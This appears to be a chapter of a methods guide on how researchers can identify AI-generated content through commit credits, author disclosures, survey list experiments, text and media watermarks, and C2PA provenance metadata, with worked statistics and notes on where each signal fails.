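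Software developers save their work as commits, which are recorded changes to the code, each with an author, a date and a short message. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands, often make the commits themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code by default ends the message with a line that names Claude as co-author, and some other agents commit under their own accounts. A researcher can collect these credits from public projects with a simple text search, and each one includes a date and the tool's name.

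A person has to fill in a form to disclose the AI's part, but an automatic credit discloses it unless the person deletes the line or changes a setting. People tend to leave defaults alone, so credits probably capture much more of an agent's work than a voluntary statement would.

When coding tools add credits to commits automatically, the gaps in the data come from the software. Code copied from a chat window or accepted from an autocomplete tool usually carries no credit, and a company can turn credits off for all its staff. One coding tool may therefore appear far ahead of another in a chart of commit credits only because it adds a credit by default. A credit also applies to the whole commit, so it looks the same whether the agent wrote a thousand lines of code or a programmer wrote them and only asked the agent to save the change.

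### Why people stay silent

*The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments covering people such as professors, analysts and managers. Participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. They lost even more trust in people whom someone else exposed. An author who wants to keep readers' trust is therefore better off staying silent only if exposure is unlikely, as it usually is for lightly edited text.

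The penalty seems to depend on what the author admits. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) with research abstracts. Readers gave the highest marks for clarity to abstracts written by a person and edited by a model, and the lowest marks for quality and trust to those written entirely by a model. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about where the text had come from. An author who follows these incentives would disclose that a model edited the text but not that a model drafted it.

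Sanctions can also discourage disclosure. The Michigan Daily, one of the two newspapers in Russell and colleagues' sample that prohibit generative AI, warns staff that they can lose their jobs for using it to produce content, so disclosing that use could get them fired. arXiv penalizes carelessness rather than AI use. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, arXiv bans authors for a year if a submission contains clear evidence that they didn't check what a language model produced. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Even so, an author might not disclose AI use, to avoid closer scrutiny.

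Many authors don't know what they have to declare. Only 35 of the 65 leading computer science conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined had a disclosure policy, and none of the four large professional societies behind many of those policies explains which details a statement should contain. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many medical journals require disclosure when AI helps to "revise" or "edit" a manuscript but not when it checks grammar. A single request to a chatbot may do both. Matsubara adds that authors can worry that a reviewer will mark down polished English that comes with an AI statement, or will wonder why someone who wrote awkwardly didn't use AI.

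Authors who write in a second language have a further reason not to disclose AI use, since admitting to AI translation reveals to reviewers that they aren't native speakers. Others no longer think of AI use as something to report. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which people said they didn't disclose AI use partly because they judged it appropriate and partly because it had become normal. These people don't think they are concealing anything, and a stricter penalty would do little to change what they disclose.

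### Measuring silence with surveys

People who hide their AI use in public may also hide it in surveys. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago examined this in *Underreporting of AI use* (2026). They note that surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by as much as 40 percentage points, and they suspect the cause is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

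Researchers asked 338 university students about their own AI use, then asked the same questions about their fellow students. The second set of questions is a form of indirect questioning, since a student who wouldn't admit to a habit may still report it as common, perhaps drawing on personal experience. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says about 60% admitted using AI themselves, compared with almost 90% when the question was about others. The typical answer for other students was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for their own use was zero to one.

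The gap doesn't directly measure lying because, as the Californian public broadcaster KQED points out in its report on the study, students may be hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. People notice classmates who have a chatbot open and overlook those who don't. If almost nobody falsely claims to use AI, 60% is a minimum for these students, but 90% may be well above the true figure.

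A list experiment asks people only about themselves. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them, so no individual answer reveals whether the sensitive one is. Because the groups are random, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

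In a hypothetical example, 1,000 researchers are split into two groups of 500. One group sees a short list of four statements, such as "I reviewed a paper this year" and "I travelled to a conference abroad". The other group sees the same list plus "I published text this year that AI drafted, without disclosing it".

| | Short list (4 statements) | Long list (5 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 500 | 500 |
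| Sum of all the numbers they report | 900 | 1,175 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.35 |

The difference is 2.35 − 1.80 = 0.55, so an estimated 55% of the researchers published AI-drafted text without disclosing it. If 30% admitted this when asked directly in a separate survey, direct questioning would miss 25 percentage points, and only about 55% of those who did it (30 divided by 55) would have admitted it.

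The price of the method is precision. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.90 in the short-list group and 1.03 in the long-list group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90²/500 + 1.03²/500) ≈ 0.061.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 43% to 67%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 3 points. With 338 respondents, the number in the Chicago study, the list experiment's margin of error would be about 21 points.

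The calculation also assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people count the others, and that people count honestly. The second assumption fails for respondents to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one does. The harmless statements should therefore be a set that few people would entirely accept or entirely reject.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates. They estimated that the share who had cheated with AI was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly. However, when researchers in other studies could check answers against individual records, list experiments were sometimes no more accurate than direct questions, partly because the unfamiliar format confuses people.

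Even a perfect survey counts people rather than content, so a novelist who drafted one page with AI counts the same as a marketer who publishes fifty AI articles a day. The results can show roughly how much AI use goes undisclosed, which helps correct an estimate for nondisclosure, but they can't show whether a particular article is AI-generated.

### Which AI content disclosures over-represent

Disclosures over-represent the uses that people find easy to admit. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's data, 96.5% of ICLR disclosures mention editing the text, whereas 2.1% mention generating synthetic data. Yet the 109 computer scientists they surveyed thought disclosure was more necessary for synthetic data, which they rated 4.02 on a scale from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary), than for editing, which they rated below 2.5. Some of the gap in disclosures must exist because nearly every paper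 needs editing and few need synthetic data. Even so, a collection of disclosed ICLR papers consists largely of papers that people wrote and a model polished.

The mix differs where disclosure is voluntary. Economists mostly report AI's work on code and data, much as they would thank a research assistant. Among mathematicians in De Bie's sample, 53 of the 61 papers that disclose AI use report help with the mathematics itself. On the open web, Originality.ai found disclosures overwhelmingly on niche sites and blogs, and none from well-known names.

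Papers that disclose AI use also differ from those that don't. Fourie compared papers by the same economist and found that those disclosing AI use named an average of 0.55 more research assistants than those without a disclosure, which averaged 0.83. The disclosing papers were also about a tenth longer. Economists may use AI most on their largest projects, or teams that keep careful records may both thank their assistants and report their software. Under either explanation, the disclosed papers are not typical of papers made with AI.

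Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged six of the 15 articles that disclosed help with writing, and Fourie's flagged one in seven disclosing papers. These figures should not be read as sensitivities of 40% and 14%, because the language model may have changed only a few sentences or none at all. Wolfrath and colleagues declined to recalibrate their detector on the 15 articles for this reason. A usable test set would include only disclosures that report drafting and would name the task beside each label, which would leave far fewer examples.

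### When a disclosure is false

Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. In it, authors say they used AI to polish the language but not for the ideas or analysis, and they accept full responsibility. The disclosure may be accurate for some of these papers but can't be for all of them. The detector Pangram flags it as AI-generated. Before treating disclosures as evidence, researchers should search for duplicates and code the AI's task in those papers as unknown.

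A template can also lead authors to overstate their AI use. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society whose policy 21 of the conferences cite, offers a sample disclosure that lists text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations as generated by ChatGPT. It also advises authors who are unsure to disclose. Someone who used ChatGPT for one table and pasted in the sample would have declared a largely AI-generated paper. Automatic commit credits can similarly overstate AI's role. Authors also have a reason to disclose trivial use, because a statement made in advance can help them if a detector later flags their work.

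Authors probably understate their AI use more often than they overstate it, given the penalties, and understatement is harder to catch. An author may admit to "proofreading" when a model rewrote every paragraph. De Bie notes that the word is also ambiguous in mathematics, where proofreading an argument is very different from checking its language.

A flat denial of AI use is the riskiest disclosure to rely on, since a researcher may take it as proof of human work. Six of De Bie's 152 papers contain one. A detector can cast doubt on a denial about prose, but it can't test a claim that no AI helped to find a proof. Only drafts, chat logs or a witness could do that. A paper from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a safer example of human writing than a recent one whose author denies using AI.

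## Reading watermarks

A watermark can identify AI text even when its author discloses nothing. The provider's software adds the mark while the model writes, and the mark stays in the wording when someone copies the text. However, checking for it requires the provider's secret key, so outside researchers depend on the provider for access. Many ordinary uses of AI also leave a mark too faint to detect.

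### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely. Watermarking changes how the software picks the token.

The easiest scheme to follow is the "green list", which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. *OpenStamp* (2026), a paper on watermarking openly released models, describes its steps:

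1. The software combines a secret key with the last token or last few tokens, and uses the result to put part of the vocabulary on a green list. The selection looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
2. It slightly raises the model's scores for the green tokens, then picks the next token as usual.
3. It repeats this for every token, with a new green list each time.

The word "grey" may therefore be on the green list in one sentence and not in the next, and readers see only ordinary prose. To check a text, the detector rebuilds each green list from the key and the preceding tokens, then counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the prompt.

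### Testing a passage

Suppose the green list always contains half the vocabulary. Text written without the key will be about half green, whether a person or another company's model wrote it. A passage of 200 tokens would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. If the detector counts 120, the passage's score is

z = (120 − 100) / 7.07 = 2.83.

About one unmarked passage in 400 would score this high by chance. If the provider accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the cutoff is a z-score of about 2.33, or 117 green tokens out of 200.

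A 1% false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms when marked text is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts carry a watermark and the detector catches 80% of them. It correctly flags 160 posts, but it also flags 98 of the 9,800 unmarked ones, so 38% of the flagged posts are mistakes. Raising the cutoff to a z-score of 4 would remove nearly all the false alarms, but the detector would then find only about 40 of the 200 marked posts. A researcher who wants to use flagged posts as ground truth should prefer the higher cutoff.

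Repetition can also cause false alarms. Suppose an unmarked web page repeats a five-token slogan 40 times. Its 200 tokens include only five different combinations of a token and the one before it. There is a 19% chance that at least four of the five are green, which would give the page a z of at least 8.5. Detectors for this scheme avoid the problem by counting each combination once, according to *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), a study of whether watermark tests keep to their stated error rates.

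### Why short, factual and edited text scores lower

The watermark can affect only the places where the model had a real choice of words. In the passage with 120 green tokens, suppose the model had a choice at 100 of the 200 tokens and the watermark made 70% of those green. About half of the other 100 would be green by chance, which gives 70 + 50 = 120. The table applies the same assumptions to other texts. The last column is the approximate chance that the detector flags each text at a 1% false positive rate.

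| Text | Tokens | Tokens that carry the mark | Average green tokens | Average z | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay passage | 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | 70% |
| Longer essay | 800 | 400 | 480 | 5.7 | Over 99% |
| Short reply | 50 | 25 | 30 | 1.4 | 17% |
| Factual answer | 200 | 30 | 106 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Person's text, proofread by the model | 200 | 10 | 102 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Essay passage after someone changes a quarter of the tokens | 200 | 56 | 111 | 1.6 | 22% |

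The z-score grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long has twice the score. Factual text scores low because often only one next word is correct. Anthropic gives the example that after "Newton's *Principia*", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect the choice.

Editing weakens the watermark more than the number of changed words suggests, because a replacement word is green only by chance and also changes the green list for the next word. In the last row, a token still carries the mark only if neither it nor the token before it has changed, which is true of 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of tokens. If the scheme uses several preceding tokens, even fewer keep the mark.

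Mixing marked text into a longer document also hides it. If the 200-token essay passage sits in an otherwise human-written article of 2,000 tokens, the whole article has about 1,020 green tokens and a z of only 0.9. A researcher could test the article in ten separate passages, but at a 1% false positive rate per passage, an entirely human article would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one false alarm. It is better to choose the passage length before testing and set a stricter cutoff to allow for the number of passages.

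### The schemes behind Claude and ChatGPT

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, rather than raising the scores of half the vocabulary. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament, in which the key gives each one a score and higher scores tend to win. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens' scores are higher on average than chance would produce.

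Anthropic compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as random for the players, but someone who knows where in pi they started can later check whether the moves match the digits.

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* points out that there is no formula for the false positive rate of the SynthID detector used in practice, so the researchers had to calibrate the detector for each key. Anyone with access to such a detector should run a similar check on unmarked text of the same kind as their sample. For instance, forum posts from 2021 can't carry Claude's watermark, so any that the detector flags are false positives.

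OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, leaves more to chance. As OpenAI describes it, the software makes several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities at each step, and the key determines which one to use. Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a 50% chance each. One version might give them 70% and 30%, and another 30% and 70%, which average to the original odds. The software then makes a fresh random choice using the selected version, so "overcast" can still appear even when that version favours "grey".

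OpenAI says it developed textGrain to control the balance between how easy the mark is to detect and how much responses to the same prompt vary. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) gives the mathematics. An "entropy budget" limits the key's influence on each choice to a fixed fraction of the uncertainty in the model's prediction. Where only one word fits, the budget is close to zero. The limit preserves variety but leaves a weaker signal for the detector.

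The textGrain detector adds up scores instead of counting green tokens. The key assigns random numbers to groups of tokens, and the software favours groups with high numbers. The detector converts the number for each token's group into a value *Y* between 0 and 1, then adds up −log(1 − *Y*) over the passage. In unmarked text, every value of *Y* is equally likely, so each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A passage of 200 unmarked tokens therefore totals about 200, give or take 14, and exceeds 234 1% of the time. Marked text has more high values of *Y*, which raise the total.

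### How often OpenAI's detector finds the mark

OpenAI has published more detection rates than Anthropic, all at a target false positive rate of 1%. The 80% rate for 200-token passages, mentioned earlier, was for text on psychology. Rijo reports that the rate was about 95% for 400-token passages and "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where the model has less freedom in its wording.

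The drop to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words is surprisingly steep. If each edit removed only the changed word's own contribution, a detection rate of 80% would drop to a little over 50%, assuming equally long passages. The 17% rate suggests that in textGrain, too, an edit weakens the evidence from neighboring words.

Psychology is probably a favourable subject. OpenAI also tested all 24 official EU languages, using 500 prompts on varied topics that it wrote in English and translated. Spanish had the highest detection rate, at 69.0%, and Romanian the lowest, at 42.2%. English was one of the 24, so its rate on mixed topics was at most 69%. OpenAI has since found that strengthening the mark can raise detection in the languages with lower rates.

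Differences in detection rates between languages can distort comparisons between countries. At these rates, if equal numbers of Spanish and Romanian posts carried the mark, the detector would find 1.6 times as many in Spanish.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, on text it generated. It also says textGrain matched or beat the other schemes it tried, including SynthID, but Rijo notes that the company gave no figures for that comparison. OpenAI is now working with a few outside researchers, including John Thickstun of Cornell University and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich.

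### Images and audio

Image and audio watermarks don't depend on word choice, as text watermarks do. An image can have millions of pixels, and software can change many of them by amounts too small to see. A generated chart can therefore carry a mark as easily as a generated landscape, whereas a factual answer in text may carry almost none. Google DeepMind's SynthID, the most widely used system, puts its pattern into an image's pixels or inaudibly into a recording. Despite the shared name, SynthID-Text needs a separate detector.

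These watermarks often survive changes that would remove metadata, such as taking a screenshot. OpenAI warns that heavy cropping or compression can still make them undetectable, and that an audio clip can be too short to check. Clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally work best.

OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, so most earlier ChatGPT images will not have it. OpenAI's tools look only for marks associated with OpenAI. Images from Google models may also carry SynthID, so a researcher with images of unknown origin would have to use both companies' checkers.

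### Who marks text, and who can check it

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that carries a watermark | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU; API output if the customer turns it on | Output of the Gemini app and website |
| Start | August 2026 for new models, with older ones added later | Gradually from October 2026 | May 2024 |
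| Who can check text | Approved organisations, in a private preview | Approved research and academic institutions | No public check |
| Watermark in images | None announced; uses signed metadata | SynthID, which anyone can check | SynthID, which anyone can check |

Anthropic first committed to marking text from Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026, the date the EU's marking duty took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including some launched well before that date. The marks apply in Anthropic's own products, through its API, and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Text from six of the older models may lack a reliable mark if a developer has changed the default settings that control how random the output is. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the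 watermark to one region.

A detected mark means only that the text "may have been processed by Claude", in Anthropic's words. Someone may have rewritten parts of it or combined it with other material afterwards.

OpenAI said starting with the EU would let it learn from real-world use before going further. API customers who opt in can mark the output of a whole organisation or only of particular projects and models. Watermarking in the EU also covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Code has few places where another token would work equally well, so most of what Codex writes will carry little or no mark.

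Google's watermarking is older but harder to study. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) dates the marking of Gemini's text to 2024, and Information Age reports that Google marks most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In a comparison of providers, the British digital agency Opace found on 30 October 2026 that Google's public checker accepted images, video and audio but not text. A researcher may therefore have thousands of marked Gemini texts in a sample and no way to identify them.

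Stellman (2026) makes the same complaint about Claude in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic's detector preview is open to eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with some companies that must check their own output. OpenAI reviews applications for its text detector case by case and doesn't charge for checks. Customers don't get access to the detector by turning on the watermark.

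Companies have reasons to restrict who can read their watermarks. Anyone who had the key could write text that passes as Claude's. OpenAI cites the risk of false positives and missed marks. But without the provider's permission, outside researchers can't easily check the published error rates or repeat a study that relies on a detector.

OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a watermark, according to Rijo. Without the underlying score, a researcher can't apply the stricter cutoff described above or tell a passage that just missed the threshold from one with no sign of a mark. The best substitute is to run unmarked texts through the detector, count the false alarms, and restrict the analysis to longer passages.

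Image and audio checks are much easier to get. Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's web page, and OpenAI's *Content provenance* documents an API for developers to send files. The API has strict rate limits, which matter for a study of tens of thousands of images, but public-interest projects can apply for higher ones. It accepts at most 60 seconds of audio, so a researcher would have to cut a podcast into many clips and would face the same multiple-testing problem as with a long article.

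Researchers should record a negative result as "no mark found", not as "human", with a reason where possible, such as "too short" or "provider doesn't offer a check". They should also record the detector's version and the date of the check, because providers are still changing both the marks and the detectors.

### Which AI text the watermarks leave out

Researchers with access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's detectors will mostly find long, lightly edited prose written by Claude, or by ChatGPT for users in the EU, so the text they identify will not be representative of AI text in general.

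Region strongly affects what a watermark detector finds. ChatGPT's text is marked in Portugal, but in Brazil it is marked only if it came through the API from a customer who had turned marking on. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so if a researcher ran OpenAI's detector on Portuguese-language blogs, most of the ChatGPT text would probably be unmarked. AI use would then seem concentrated in Portugal. In a sample of American blogs, detectors for ChatGPT and Claude would find plenty of Claude text and almost no ChatGPT text, even if ChatGPT were much more popular among the bloggers.

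A chart of watermark detections from August to December 2026 should show a sharp rise even if people used AI exactly as much as before, because companies were adding watermarks to more models. Anthropic lists which older models now have watermarks but not when each one got them, so researchers can't simply exclude text written before its model was watermarked. Comparing only models that had watermarks from launch would be safer, but the detector may not identify which model wrote a text.

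Watermarks are of little use on much of social media because the text is too short. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary agreement that major providers have signed, does not require a watermark in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Most comments, captions and product reviews are shorter than that. Even when a provider does watermark them, they seldom contain enough words for a detector to work.

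Watermarks and disclosures also tend to cover different kinds of AI use. Most authors at the ICLR conference who disclose AI use say a model edited their text, and light editing may leave no detectable mark. Someone who publishes hundreds of unedited AI articles without a disclosure is much easier to find with a watermark. A researcher who combines the two may find few items with both labels, even if neither label is wrong.

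Each provider's key detects only that provider's marks, so a negative result from Anthropic doesn't rule out Gemini. A European Commission (2026) study of text-marking techniques includes interoperability, the feasibility of detecting any provider's marks in a unified way, among its five criteria. For now, a researcher has to apply to each company separately and can't check text from companies that offer no detector.

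Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are largely missing from watermark data. The providers of Claude and ChatGPT add watermarks as their servers choose tokens. With a downloaded model, the person running it controls that step, and the developer may never see the text. Researchers have proposed putting the watermark into the model itself. *OpenStamp* does this by altering the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each token. GaussMark adds random noise to some of the model's weights and uses that noise as the key.

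Developers can also use published software to add a watermark to an open-weight model. According to InfoQ (2026), Google has released its text watermarking for use with Hugging Face, a popular platform for open models. But each developer would use a private key, and Google's detector wouldn't recognise the watermark. A researcher who found such a text would need to know which key to ask for and whom to ask.

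## Reading C2PA metadata

Anyone can read C2PA metadata with free software, without a provider's key or permission. The metadata usually names the company behind the tool that made the file. It is much easier to lose than a watermark because it is stored alongside the image rather than in its pixels.

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies choose whether to follow its standard.

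### One picture's record

Suppose the travel agency from the first section generated its beach picture with a tool that follows the standard. The tool writes a record called a manifest into the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes its parts:

1. Assertions are statements about where the picture came from and what happened to it.
2. One assertion contains a hash, a short code that software computes from the file's bytes. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, so the hash ties the manifest to this file.
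3. The claim lists the assertions.
4. The signature covers the claim. The tool creates it with the signer's private key, and a certificate names the signer.

The statement about AI is in a list of actions. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers, gives an example (shortened here):

```
"action": "c2pa.created",
"digitalSourceType": "…/trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
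"softwareAgent": { "name": "Tool XYZ" }
```

The `digitalSourceType` field declares AI generation. The value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means a model trained on existing content made the picture. A camera photo has `digitalCapture` instead. The guide lists the field as optional, so a valid manifest may not show whether AI was involved.

To check the file, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It skips the part of the file that holds the manifest (51,179 bytes in the guide's example), because a manifest can't contain a hash of itself. The program then checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list, which names the issuers whose certificates C2PA accepts.

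According to docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, part of the documentation for C2PA's open-source software, the validation result is "Invalid", "Valid" or "Trusted". "Valid" means the hash and signature are correct, and "Trusted" means the certificate also traces back to an accepted issuer. The difference matters because anyone can make a certificate with any name on it.

The agency then removes a hotel from the picture. A photo editor that follows the standard adds a second manifest and keeps the first. The AI declaration may then be only in the older manifest, so a researcher who reads just the newest one could miss it. Another editor might discard the metadata. A third might copy the old manifest into the changed file. The hash would then no longer match, and validation would return "Invalid" even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

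### The unsigned IPTC tag

The `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` value comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry. A tool can write the same value into a picture's ordinary IPTC metadata without a manifest, hash or signature. This is simpler, but anyone with a metadata editor can add, change or delete the tag without leaving any sign in the file.

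People rarely have a reason to add a false AI tag, so the tag is useful evidence. The main exception is someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph. Some tools use other fields, such as "creator" or "contributor" for the generator's name, so a search for the IPTC value alone will miss their output.

### What a valid signature proves

A "Trusted" result shows who signed the manifest and that the parts of the file covered by the hash haven't changed since it was signed. It doesn't show that the manifest's statements are true. C2PA leaves that judgment to people, and its guiding principles rule out deciding whether provenance data is "good" or "bad".

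The signer doesn't vouch for every statement in the manifest. The manifest separates "created" assertions, which the signer makes itself, from "gathered" ones, which the signer's software copied from elsewhere, such as a camera model from older metadata. The Content Authenticity Initiative says its development kit treats everything except the hash as gathered unless the developer changes the settings. A researcher should therefore record whether the AI declaration is created or gathered.

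A signed statement deserves less trust when someone would gain from faking it. An image generator's provider has little to gain from falsely declaring that the generator made a picture, so a signed AI declaration is among the strongest public labels available. A signed statement that a camera took a picture is riskier to trust, because people who want to pass off AI images as photographs have a reason to forge it.

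Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found several ways to mislead the checking tools. The hash can leave out parts of a file besides the manifest, and the team changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without the checker detecting the change. They also replaced the timestamp that shows when someone signed a file. A researcher who uses signing dates to compare images from before and after the EU's marking duty began should also look for other evidence of the date.

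The team concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. But their attacks take deliberate effort, and a researcher counting ordinary AI images will probably overlook far more of them because the metadata is missing than because someone forged it.

### The Nikon failure

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update for its Z6III camera that let registered users load a certificate and sign their photos. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service.

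The photographer Adam Horshack found that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots, could be used to sign a picture from a camera without a certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he later generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and got the camera to sign an exact digital copy. A researcher who treated camera-signed files as real photographs would have misclassified this image.

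Nikon told its customers in September that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. But the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default. Months later, Adobe's checker still reported the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation.

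Turning on the revocation check flags the pug image, but it also rejects every genuine photograph signed with the revoked certificates. A researcher can't tell from the revocation alone which pictures were fakes.

### How many generators attach metadata

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty took effect. They saved at least two images from each and checked them for metadata, C2PA records and any invisible watermarks they had a detector for. The table groups the systems by where the underlying model came from.

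| Type of system | Tested | Any machine-readable mark | Any metadata | C2PA metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Another company's model, through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Another developer's model under the app's own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All systems | 50 | 19 | 12 | 5 |

The team found C2PA metadata only in images from ChatGPT, Adobe's Firefly, Runway, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat. Apps that used a developer's model often lacked the marking feature in that developer's own product. The true number of systems that add the metadata may be a little higher, because some had no download button and the team's way of saving their images could have removed it.

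Large companies have since adopted C2PA more widely. Of the ten tools whose outputs Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded to social media in September 2026, six attached C2PA metadata. Five of those six were also in the earlier survey, in which ChatGPT, Firefly and Runway attached it but Gemini and Grok did not.

Researchers should look for more than C2PA, because the other four tools marked their output in other ways. Meta's image had only the unsigned IPTC value. Files from Kling and HappyHorse had a field named "AIGC", which appears to follow China's labelling rules. Luma's output had a visible watermark but no metadata about AI. The test didn't cover the small apps that made up much of the earlier sample, so it can't show whether the EU's rules have changed those apps' behaviour.

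### Which files keep the metadata

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the files online that carry C2PA metadata. The nearest figure is from 2018 and covers copyright metadata. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) cites a study by Imatag, a company that sells image watermarking, which found copyright metadata on only 3% of images on the internet. Copyright metadata is rare even though photographers have a financial reason to keep it, so the share of files with C2PA metadata is probably small too.

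According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip C2PA metadata. C2PA acknowledges that its standard offers no protection against someone removing the whole manifest.

These losses multiply. Suppose 600 of 1,000 AI images online come from tools that attach C2PA metadata. If half of those 600 reach the web as original files, and websites keep the metadata on one in five of those files, only 60 images still have it, a labelling rate of 6%. If 20% of all images are AI-generated, the formula from the first section still gives a 19% chance that an image without the metadata is AI-generated.

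The 60 surviving images would also be unrepresentative. A company that posts a Firefly image directly on its website is far more likely to keep the metadata than someone who makes a deepfake with an open-weight model and shares a screenshot. A sample of images with C2PA metadata will therefore contain too many from well-known tools and too few that people have edited or reposted.

Signed photographs are also a selected group. Canon (2026) introduced its signing system in May for just two cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and aimed it at news organisations. A detector tested on signed AI images and signed photographs might do well just by recognising the look of press photography, and could still do badly on holiday snaps.

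### Real photographs marked as AI

If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a litter bin from a real picture, the picture's metadata may contain the value `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. Adding a crowd of protesters would produce the same value, because it covers any picture with at least one element from a generative tool. A researcher who counts every such picture as AI-generated will include photographs that are almost entirely real. Photographers complained about Meta's "Made with AI" label for this reason in 2024.

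A case-insensitive search for `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` also finds the composite value, whose name contains that string. Researchers should match the whole value and code composites separately. Some manifests include a thumbnail of the earlier version, so an annotator can see what changed and apply the study's own threshold for what counts as AI-generated.

### The privacy objection

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people film abuses, has long warned that provenance records could expose the people who make recordings. A record that helps viewers trust a video of police violence could also help the police find whoever filmed it. WITNESS wants provenance systems to show how someone made content without requiring them to reveal who they are.

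C2PA lists privacy among its design goals and strongly encourages companies to let creators control which data they include. The standard also lets software leave details such as location outside the hash, so that people can remove them later without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues used this exclusion to insert a false location. They suggest using additional signatures to protect the data while still allowing people to remove it.

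World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* raises the concern that the records give organisations a new source of data to store and use. This also applies to researchers, because a large collection of manifests may contain names, locations and thumbnails of pictures before their owners edited them. A study should therefore keep only the fields it needs.

The objection also affects how to interpret a missing record, because people who film in dangerous places have good reason to remove metadata or never turn it on. A researcher who treated unsigned footage as suspicious would be most likely to doubt the people who took the greatest risk to record it.

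### Coding valid, invalid and absent records

The table assumes that the researcher has read every manifest in the file and turned on the revocation check.

| What the check finds | How to code the file |
|---|---|
| Trusted signature, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | AI-generated; suitable as ground truth for that file |
| Trusted signature, composite value | Contains AI elements, extent unknown; send to an annotator |
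| Trusted signature, `digitalCapture` | Camera-signed; probably a photograph, but look for later AI edits |
| Trusted signature, no source type | Signed, with no information about AI |
| Valid signature, signer not on the trust list | AI use declared or not declared, signer unconfirmed |
| Unsigned IPTC tag or similar field | AI use declared, unsigned |
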